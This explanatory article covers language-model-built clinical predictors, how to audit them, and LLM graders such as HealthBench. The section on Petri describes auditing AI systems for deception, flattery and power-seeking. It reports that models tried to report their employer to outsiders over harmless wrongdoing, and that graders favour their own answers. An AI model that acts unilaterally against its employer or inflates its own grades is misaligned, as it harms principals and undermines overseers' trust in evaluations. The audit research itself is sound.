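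The team could not have found the next fault by reading the third list. The overall AUC was 0.90, but when the team calculated it separately for each campus, it was 0.93 at Oakland, which had supplied three quarters of the patients, and only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Once the team knew about the gap, they could use the questions to help explain it. Loss of consciousness had a weight of 4.34, which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by about 77. It separated injured from uninjured children well at Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more serious cases, but not at Mission Bay.

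For the fourth round, the team weighted the two campuses equally when fitting the model. The AUC stayed at 0.93 at Oakland and rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay. The weight for unconsciousness fell to 1.58, so unconsciousness now multiplies the odds by about 4.9.

One question on the final list looks pointless because it asks whether a child in a dataset of head injuries had experienced head trauma. The team checked the model's answers and found that 95% were "yes". The remaining cases included children with no reliable history and a suspected injury that nobody had seen, such as an abandoned child. A reader could not have guessed from the wording what a "no" meant. The question hardly affects the score, though, because its weight of 0.08 changes the odds by only 8%.

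Feng and colleagues compared HACHI's final score with PECARN, the rule emergency doctors use most often for this decision. PECARN had an AUC of 0.75 when a language model extracted its items from the same notes. A list of risk factors made once, to imitate an expert who never revises it, had an AUC of 0.88. At a threshold that caught 91% of the brain injuries, HACHI's score correctly cleared 81% of the children without one. PECARN caught 94% and correctly cleared 56%.

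These figures do not show that hospitals should replace PECARN. Doctors use it at the bedside, where they can examine the child, and its designers wanted it to miss almost no injuries. A score that misses 9% of injuries would need a much lower threshold to meet that goal. HACHI's 81% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 55% to 88%.

### Three rounds on kidney injury after surgery

The second task was to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within seven days of general surgery. An anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists used preoperative notes from 800 patients who developed it and 800 who did not. Blood tests determined the outcome, so the search could not succeed by finding the diagnosis in the notes. This time the score had ten questions.

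The first list asked about conditions such as diabetes, a fast heartbeat and swelling, and had an AUC of only 0.60. The team noticed that all the questions concerned the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. The language model had looked only for patient characteristics because the standard instructions told it to. The team broadened the instructions to include the surgery, asked for more specific questions, and added the anaesthetist's examples of risk factors. The second list included exploratory abdominal surgery and minimally invasive surgery, and the AUC rose to 0.70.

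A reader can approve each of the ten questions and still have a poor list, because the list may omit a whole category. Noticing the omission takes knowledge of the subject, and a short list in plain language makes it easier to see.

In the third round, the team worried that two clinicians might answer the same question differently for the same patient. They required each question to include examples, so the one about tachycardia now added "e.g., heart rate > 100 bpm or palpitations". They also told the model to consider the patient's medications. The AUC rose again on the original validation cases but not on later patients.

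| Score | AUC, operations up to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One-off list of 30 risk factors | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Existing kidney score, applied to the notes | 0.65–0.66 | 0.67 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that precise definitions made the answers more consistent and so improved the predictions. The results for later patients provide little support for this, and the third round also changed the instructions about medications. The broader search in the second round produced most of the gain in both periods.

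Definitions are still useful because they tell the reader what a yes answer includes. The final question about obesity lists "high BMI or overweight status" as examples. Many overweight people are not obese by the usual medical definition, so a reader who sees only the short label "obesity" and its weight of 0.39 would misjudge whom it applies to. A clinician who reads the full question could notice the broader definition and object to it.

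Each round took the team about one to two hours, which is little time for a clinical score. Feng and colleagues found that letting the search run longer by itself brought no significant improvement, so the gains probably came from the team's changes. But the evidence is limited, because both studies used old records from a single academic medical centre and the doctors who reviewed the questions had also co-written the paper. Only one team worked on each task, so nobody knows how often other doctors would have caught the brain bleed or the missing surgical questions. The review page also showed performance on test cases after every round, which could have steered the team towards changes that happened to suit those cases.

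The studies also measured predictions rather than the accuracy of the answers. Feng and colleagues rely on earlier research for that accuracy. The team looked at individual answers when a question puzzled them, as with head trauma. If the answers to an ordinary-looking question, such as the one about headaches, had been systematically wrong, the team would have had no reason to look at them.

### Taking the language model out of use

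HACHI's scores are short enough that clinicians could answer the questions themselves while seeing the patient, as Feng and colleagues propose. The score would then resemble PECARN, and nobody would have to explain how a neural network had read the note. This meets the central objection to these predictors for an individual patient's prediction. But the language model would still have shaped the score, because it proposed the questions and its answers determined the weights.

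A clinician at the bedside would also answer different questions from the model. One question in the fourth list is "Does the note mention the patient having normal gait?" The model answered yes for 56% of the children. The rest include any child whose gait nobody recorded. A clinician who answers no presumably means that the child walks abnormally, and neither yes nor no would fit a baby too young to walk.

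Feng and colleagues describe the answers as yes or no, but the prompt they published for the first round on head injuries asks for a probability between 0 and 1. If the language model gave many intermediate values, the predictor's weights would apply to a scale that a clinician ticking yes or no does not use.

Even perfect answers can make the predicted risks wrong if the rule was fitted to imperfect ones. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients have missed an appointment, and the model answers yes for 180, half of them wrongly. Of the patients who missed an appointment, 30% return to hospital, compared with 10% of the others, so 20% of these 180 return. A rule fitted to the model's answers therefore predicts a 20% risk after a yes, but if every answer were correct, the risk after a yes would be 30%.

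A nurse who makes no mistakes then takes over answering the question. The nurse answers yes only for the 100 patients who really missed an appointment. Of these patients, 30% return, but the rule still predicts 20%. The answers and the ranking of patients have both improved, but the predicted risk is now too low for the patients who need attention. Refitting the rule to the nurse's answers would correct this.

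Medical statisticians know the general problem well. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when people measure a score's inputs differently in use than in development. Their simulations showed that the change can make predicted risks systematically wrong and weaken the ranking of patients, sometimes enough to make a score clinically useless. They warn that the score itself may change how inputs are measured, because doctors who know which inputs matter may check them more carefully in patients they already suspect of having the condition. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* adds that performance can vary with the observer when an input is subjective. Altered mental status and headache in a small child are both subjective inputs.

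A hospital can estimate how much its predictions will worsen before it changes how an input is measured. In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose choosing an input that staff will measure differently, describing mathematically how the new measurement relates to the old one, finding plausible sizes for the difference in earlier research, and simulating the effect on predictions. In their simulations, the AUC fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58, mainly when the new measurement contained more random error. They studied continuous measurements such as body mass index, so the procedure applies to yes/no questions but these AUC figures do not.

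A hospital could test HACHI's head-injury score directly by having clinicians answer the five questions for a series of ordinary patients before any scan, while the model answers them from the notes. This would show which questions the clinicians and the model answer differently, and how often two clinicians agree. The hospital should also recalculate the AUC and compare predicted with actual risks at each campus. Comparing the risks is necessary even if the answers match, because nearly half of the children in HACHI's data had a brain injury, a far higher share than is usual in an emergency department. Some questions might not help when clinicians answer them, because the search chose questions for which the model's answers predicted the outcome.

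### Using a language model only in training

Another way to remove the language model is to use it to help build a predictor that ordinary software can run. Singh and colleagues' phrase dictionary works this way, as does Aug-Tree, a second method in the same paper. Aug-Tree builds a decision tree, which classifies a text through a series of checks for phrases. Each check starts with a phrase that separates the training texts well, such as "good". GPT-3 generates 100 similar phrases, and the program drops those that make the separation worse. The finished check tests whether the text contains any phrase on the resulting list.

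Readers can inspect these lists. Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original, and their average ratings on four datasets were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for randomly paired lists. The list for "good" includes "solid" and "pleasing", but also "highly" and "unwavering", which a reader might reasonably delete. The whole dictionary is harder to review, since one set of film reviews contained 108,800 different three-word phrases, but anyone can look up a particular phrase. The dictionary's weights also correlated more closely with people's ratings of how positive each phrase was than an ordinary phrase-counting model's weights did (a rank correlation of 0.63 against 0.39).

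The dictionary can also estimate a weight for a phrase absent from the training texts, but this requires the language model again. A developer who wants the predictor to run without neural networks has to turn this option off.

More recent language models can write the rules themselves. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) give a model up to 100 labelled examples and ask it to write one rule as a short piece of code. Their program, CLIPPER, tests the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to the examples the current rules get wrong, and prompts the model for another rule. The final predictor adds up the weights of the rules that apply, without calling a language model. On tables of data, the typical rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings.

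CLIPPER made fewer errors than an older rule-learning program that saw the same samples of 100 examples (22.5% against 23.4% with 1,200 training cases), and its advantage on text was much larger. Some of this advantage came from general knowledge, since errors increased when Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes.

These methods use the same software to compute features in training and in use, so they avoid the change of annotator that comes with switching to clinicians. But they cannot check what a note means. One CLIPPER rule searches a patient's note for a high creatinine value, a sign of poor kidney function. A programmer can see exactly which patterns the rule accepts, but the rule would miss a note that describes failing kidneys without the number. A phrase list for missed appointments would wrongly match "no missed appointments" unless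 somebody had thought of that wording.

### What lay users changed

The doctors who reviewed HACHI could change the questions, but most people who use a predictor can at best change its answers to them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether changing the answers helps. In their final sample of 705 people, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the predictor got right, and nobody was told during the task which classifications were correct.

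Bogani and colleagues divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group worked without the predictor's help. Another saw the predictor's label. A third also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for sparrows, in blue if the predictor had detected them and in grey if not. The last group could also click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the label changed.

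| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts were more accurate than people who worked alone. The comparison with people who saw only the predictor's label matters more, because it shows what the concepts add. That gain was 2 to 4 percentage points and was not statistically significant in either study. The label alone, from a predictor that was right 80% of the time, had already raised people's accuracy to about 80%.

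The concepts did help when the predictor was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw the concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The difference was only just significant, and there was no significant difference of this kind in the sparrow study.

People who could change the concepts were more likely to change those the predictor had got wrong than those it had got right, but they left most mistakes alone. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. For sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. In this group, 36% of people for emails and 35% for sparrows never changed anything.

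Changing a concept was associated with better decisions only for the sparrows. People classified 88% of the photographs correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not, while for emails the figures were 82% and 83%. Excluding people who never changed a concept raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% with the label alone. But participants chose whether to change concepts, so those who did may have been more attentive and therefore more accurate anyway. Bogani and colleagues think this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Their argument is suggestive at best, since attention may matter more when comparing two similar birds.

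The emails were harder to correct partly because people can disagree about whether a concept is present. Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the test items and agreed on 90% of them for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails. Language models had produced the original labels for the email concepts, using examples from experts. Some of the "mistakes" that participants left uncorrected may therefore have been reasonable readings.

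The display also hid part of the calculation. The predictor used soft values, but people saw only blue or grey boxes. The instructions warned that the same combination of boxes could lead to different labels, because the label also depended on how strongly the system had detected each concept. Participants therefore could not work out the label from the boxes, even if they knew what each one meant. Clicking on a box replaced its soft value with a full yes or no, which could change the prediction even when the person and the predictor roughly agreed. Corrections can also make predictions worse when the soft values carry extra information, as they did in several of the image classifiers.

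In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could see the concepts but not change them seemed more likely to reject a correct label as the number of wrong concepts increased. People who could change the concepts did not show this tendency. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts, so the finding needs another test.

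The comparison with people who worked alone is also less reliable in the sparrow study. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and the group that worked alone lost far more people than the others. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually careful, which would make the predictor look less helpful than it was.

Bogani and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each concept on labelled examples, rather than prompting a language model, and some of the classifiers were poor. The one for emails that ask the reader to open an attachment found only 7% of such emails in the test set, although the predictor as a whole classified 92% of emails correctly. A current language model would probably recognise these requests much more often. Readers would then have fewer mistakes to find, but they might also have less reason to keep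 looking. A third of participants never clicked, which suggests that many readers would not look at all.

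## What an auditor can and cannot check

Many participants in Bogani and colleagues' study never changed a concept, but checking is an auditor's job. An auditor can also ask for the stored answers, the documents they were based on, and permission to run the answering model again, which ordinary readers rarely get.

An auditor may examine a predictor that uses a question list, such as the readmission score. An auditor may also have a language model answer a list of questions about another AI system's behaviour and use the answers as evidence about that system.

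### Reading the rule and sampling the answers

The auditor reads the final rule first because this takes the least work. The auditor then recomputes some predictions from the stored answers and weights. If the results don't match the predictor's output, the documentation is missing a step, perhaps a rule for combining the answers from several parts of a long note. The auditor can also check the questions for the kind of flaw that clinicians found in HACHI's, such as a question that revealed the diagnosis.

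An auditor can also use the rule to see which answers can change a decision. Suppose the hospital phones every patient whose predicted risk of readmission is at least 50%. The intercept is −2, so the weights of the yes answers must add up to at least 2. Living alone (0.8) and missed appointments (1.2) add up to exactly 2, and no other pair reaches it, so a patient gets a call only if both answers are yes. The question about new medication, with a weight of 0.5, never affects who gets a call, so an auditor with little time should concentrate on the other two.

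The next step is to compare answers with the notes. The auditor draws notes at random, has someone answer the question without seeing the model's answer, and counts the differences. If the model's error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ answers is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

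For 300 answers without an error, this is 1.0%, with 95% confidence.

Checking the model's answers for a sample of 300 patients is a weak test of a question whose answer is rarely yes. Suppose the question is whether the patient is homeless, and the true answer is yes for 2% of patients. The sample would contain about six homeless patients. A model that misses a quarter of all homeless patients but makes no other mistakes is wrong for only 0.5% of patients, and there is a 22% chance that the sample would contain none of its mistakes.

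| What the auditor checked without finding an error | What the check limits | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers to one question | Wrong answers to that question | 1.0% |
| 300 answers spread evenly over ten questions | Wrong answers to any one question | 9.5% |
| 6 patients whose true answer is yes | Missed yeses | 39% |
| 29 patients whose true answer is yes | Missed yeses | 9.8% |

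An auditor would have to read about 1,450 randomly sampled notes to find 29 homeless patients. It takes less reading to start from another source, such as referrals to a housing service, and check whether the model answered yes for those patients. But this tests the model only on referred patients, whose notes may describe their homelessness more clearly than most.

Checking only the model's yes answers is much quicker than checking all its answers, but it misses cases where the model wrongly answered no. The auditor should also compare the model's error rates for patients who returned to hospital and patients who didn't, because errors related to the outcome can give a question the wrong weight in the predictor.

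### Swapping the model and pinning its version

The auditor can then run a second language model on the same notes, leave the final rule unchanged, and list the predictions that change. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this list. In the brain-scan study, replacing LLaMA-3 with RoBERTa changed more than a tenth of the answers but hardly affected accuracy.

If a yes/no question has a right answer and two models disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 12% of notes therefore means their error rates average at least 6%. In the readmission score, most of these disagreements wouldn't change who gets called. If 30% of patients live alone, and living alone is unrelated to missing appointments, disagreement about missed appointments on 12% of notes changes the decision for 3.6% of patients, or 36 in a thousand. A nurse could read the notes for all 36.

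Agreement between two models is weak evidence that their answers are correct, because models that make the same mistakes agree more often without being more accurate. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of notes. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of notes and share a wrong answer on 1%. If four fifths of their mistakes fall on the same notes, they disagree on only 4% and share a wrong answer on 8%.

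The second model should therefore come from a different developer. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, compared language models as monitors that rate the severity of AI behaviour. It found that Anthropic's models in particular gave very similar judgements, and that averaging ratings from several developers' models was consistently better than running one model several times. Its reference ratings came from a review by several models, so they could contain mistakes that all the models share.

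Swapping the language model can also shift every prediction in the same direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores all correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below them. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on their human scores but failed on one strict model's scores.

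The human scores came from essay-correction websites and are only a rough standard, but the 219-point gap between the models doesn't depend on them. Similarly, if a hospital score switched to a language model that answers yes slightly more often, many more patients could cross the threshold for a call even if their ranking hardly changed.

Adjusting the strict model's scores to match human scores on 100 essays reduced wrongful fails to 10% of all essays, but 16% now wrongly passed.

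The developer should also pin the answering model, which means recording its exact version and not letting it change unnoticed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, four of them successive versions of one product. The average score shifted in every pair, by between 19 and 133 points, and shifted most between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. If another company runs the model, the developer may lose access to the pinned version, as Sunkavalli did with Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study.

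Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions of the model would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Checking yes/no answers takes a larger fixed set. If an update changes 1% of answers, an auditor needs 300 notes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. If a model's answers vary between identical runs, as Claude Sonnet 5's did, only changes beyond that variation are evidence of an update.

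Even with a pinned model, the auditor has to repeat the sampling from time to time, because the notes may change.

### What European law requires of an explanation

People affected by a prediction may be entitled to check it too. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court as case C-203/22.

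According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), EU data protection law requires a company that assesses a person's credit automatically to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

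The Court did not rule on predictors built from a language model's answers. For such a predictor, a list of the questions with their answers and weights would probably come closer to the required explanation than the model's code, but it might still be incomplete. The company could truthfully tell someone that a different answer about missed payments would have changed the result, but the language model inferred that answer from the personal data in the file. To find out which change to the file would have changed the result, the company would have to edit the file and run the language model again.

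### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, evaluates AI systems with lists of questions. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the system under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote the criteria for judging the replies, and there are 48,562 different criteria according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). A language model called the grader decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The criteria vary from one conversation to the next, whereas hospital scores use fixed lists.

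The final rule is also a weighted sum, but physicians chose the weights. Each criterion has a number of points $p_k$, which is negative for something a reply should not do. If $a_k$ is 1 when the grader says the reply meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, the score for the reply is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k p_k a_k}{\sum_k \max(p_k, 0)}$$

In an invented example, someone writes about chest pain. A reply earns 7 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 for asking when the pain began, and loses 5 for suggesting they wait to see whether it passes. The reply "Call an ambulance, do not wait" should score 7/10, or 70%. If the grader mistakes "do not wait" for advice to wait, the score falls to 20%. Anyone who reads the grader's verdict on each criterion can find this mistake.

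*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) prints the grader's instructions. The grader judges one criterion at a time, giving an explanation and a verdict of true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the reply must meet all of them. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means that the reply did the undesirable thing, and the instructions include examples so that the grader does not take "true" to mean the reply was good.

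OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had judged the same replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. Macro F1 is stricter than simple agreement. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

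OpenAI reports that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But physicians split on 22.5% of the cases in which several of them judged the same criterion for the same reply. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test conversations could therefore reduce some of the disagreement, though the missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

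Hisada and colleagues checked newer graders while adapting 79 of the conversations to Japan. Pairs of physicians who judged the same reply agreed on 75.6% of the criteria. A group that included physicians settled the disagreements, and the researchers compared nine grader set-ups with the final verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best result, with an F1 of 0.85. GPT-6.1-Sol came last with 0.80.

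The best graders were probably about as reliable as one physician, or slightly less so. Compared with the settled verdicts, the two physicians had F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.90, though these are somewhat inflated because the physicians' own judgements helped produce those verdicts. Compared with each other, the physicians had an F1 of only 0.76. This doesn't show that the graders were better, because settled verdicts contain fewer mistakes than one physician's and so are easier to match.

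When the chosen grader judged the same replies again, it gave the same verdict in 92% to 94% of cases. It agreed with a grader from another developer in 86% of cases.

The Japanese study also shows why an auditor should check individual verdicts as well as overall scores. Hisada and colleagues graded replies from 18 AI systems twice, once using criteria they had only translated and once using criteria physicians had adapted. A translated criterion might, for example, require a reply to mention a foreign ambulance number. The systems ranked similarly under both versions. But where the wording of a criterion had changed, the verdict changed 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when the grader judged again using the same wording.

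### Errors that no criterion covers

A perfect grader would still miss a mistake that no criterion covers. To measure how often this happens, Farrow, Li and colleagues (*When Rubrics Fail*, 2026) copied replies by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench conversations and had another model insert one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, into each copy. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

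The graders then scored both versions, and most often they tied. Counting each tie as half a win, the AUC was 0.599, so the correct version won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. When Farrow and colleagues repeated part of the test with two other graders, ties were still the most common result. That suggests the main problem was the list of criteria rather than the choice of grader.

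HealthBench has about eleven criteria per conversation in this sample. HealthBench Professional, a related test for professionals, has about two, and its scores distinguished the correct replies from the altered ones barely better than chance. Clinicians agreed that dosage errors mattered, but these were among the hardest to detect because a physician writing criteria can't foresee every wrong number a reply might contain.

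Checking every claim in a reply against search results flagged the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs where the scores had tied. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies, and Farrow and colleagues could not say how many of those claims were wrong. An auditor using this method would therefore find either many false alarms or many real errors that the criteria had missed.

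### Petri's scores for behaviour

Petri is a tool for finding bad behaviour in AI systems, such as deceiving or flattering users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI model finding evidence of fraud while working in a company's office. One language model, the auditor, invents the details, plays the user, and simulates any tools the system under test tries to use. Another, the judge, reads the finished transcript and scores it on dimensions such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, and these scores resemble soft answers.

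In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 14 models through 111 situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every new Claude model. According to the current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the tool now includes over 170 situations, and Meridian Labs develops it with a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

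Petri has weaker published support from human judgement than HealthBench. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with people reading the same transcripts. It calls the evaluation "very provisional" and recommends reading transcripts as well as comparing scores. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, which documents a similar tool called SimpleAudit, reports a check that needs no human labels. The check tests whether scores separate safe systems from unsafe ones, depend mainly on the system under test, and stay stable when the audit is repeated. Both Petri and SimpleAudit passed. But a judge that measured politeness and labelled it honesty could also pass if the safe systems happened to be more polite.

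People could fill this gap with fairly little effort, because 111 transcripts per model are few enough to read. Petri highlights the most worrying transcripts, which makes false alarms easy to find. Behaviour that the judge overlooked is in the transcripts with low scores. An auditor who reads 111 of those at random and finds nothing wrong can conclude that the judge missed bad behaviour in at most 2.7% of them. That would not rule out a kind of deception that occurs in one conversation in a hundred.

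A single transcript can still be valuable even if the average scores are not. Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report their employer to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anyone who reads such a transcript can see what the model did and judge whether it was appropriate.

### Graders that favour their own answers

Some graders are more lenient towards text they wrote themselves. Pombal and colleagues tested this first on programming tasks, where running the code shows whether a program meets each criterion. GPT-5 was the most accurate of twelve graders, judging 97% of the criteria correctly. But when a program failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as met if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had. Among programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was smaller, between 7 and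 15 in three of the four groups.

Overall accuracy would therefore have hidden the problem. An auditor needs a separate error rate for each system the grader judges, especially for the grader's own replies.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own replies about 4 points out of 100 higher than its scoring of other systems would predict. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points, while the Llama models showed no clear bias toward their own replies. The bias was stronger on criteria with negative points, and stronger on communication than on accuracy. Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts for these replies, so they used a majority vote of five language models instead. The 4 points therefore show that GPT-5 graded its own replies differently from the other models, but they don't establish that its grades were wrong.

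In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight newer models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias for an answer is

$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own author}$$

Every judge ranks the same answers, so a model can't get a high $D$ merely by writing well. The average $D$ was 1.22 places in a list of eight. All eight models favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, and neither did showing the judges who had written each answer. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians, so the results don't show whether a model or its rivals ranked its answers more accurately.

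There is less evidence that graders favour other models from the same developer. Ansari and colleagues found a preference of 1.27 places for a developer's two models, but that average includes each model's preference for itself. On HealthBench, the two larger Gemma models gave the smallest one 3 to 4 extra points, but some Llama and Qwen graders gave it just as many.

A panel of graders from several developers reduces self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on instructions that software can check, such as "no commas", a majority vote of five models was less biased than the individual models but still biased. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judge every transcript in its tests of a second version of Petri, so an auditor can check whether the Claude judge rated Claude models more favorably than the other two did.

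### When one impression colours every answer

A grader may also let an overall impression of a reply influence every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. A long list of verdicts then looks like more evidence than it is. Suppose a score averages ten criteria whose errors are equally large. If the errors are independent, the error in the average is typically about 32% as large as the error in one criterion. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.31, it is about 62% as large, because the errors tend to go in the same direction.

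Sunkavalli found that when six inexpensive models scored essays on five skills in one reply, the median correlation among the skill scores was 0.31, after allowing for the quality of the essay and the strictness of the grader. When the models scored each skill separately, the correlation fell to 0.16. People show this halo effect too. On two other sets of essays, no model showed it more strongly than the more affected of two trained human raters.

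*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its graders judge one criterion at a time, as HealthBench does, to avoid a halo, in which the verdict on one criterion influences the others. This may increase self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found to be slightly higher when graders saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list. An auditor can check for a halo by changing one fact in a reply and seeing which verdicts change. If making a dose wrong also lowers the mark for friendliness, the marks are not independent evidence.

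### Errors that the grader and the graded system share

Suppose an AI system recommends an outdated dose because its training texts contained it. A grader trained on similar texts may label the reply "gives an accurate dose" and produce a convincing explanation. Another model, or a panel of them, may make the same mistake. A person who reads the label and the explanation won't notice the error unless they know the right dose.

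A readable list allows a partial remedy: someone can write the correct dose into the criterion, so the grader only has to compare the reply with a fact that a physician supplied. Farrow and colleagues found evidence for this in a separate test with pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. The results depended heavily on the grader's capability when the criteria were general, but graders performed more alike when the criteria named the expected facts. Removing the fact-checking criteria lowered the AUC on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%.

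Question lists make disagreements easier to settle than a single overall mark does, which is a strong argument for using them. When a physician disputes a verdict, the dispute concerns one sentence in the reply and one criterion, and the physician can correct the verdict, or correct the criterion for every later reply. But somebody has to suspect the error first, so a list is much less useful for revealing a mistake that the grader, the AI system and the author of the criteria all share.

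Auditors can rely less on the grader's knowledge by planting errors themselves. If a pharmacist changes the dose in 50 replies and the grader's scores fall for only 20, the audit misses three fifths of such errors. Auditors can measure this rate without another language model, but it applies only to the kinds of error the pharmacist planted.
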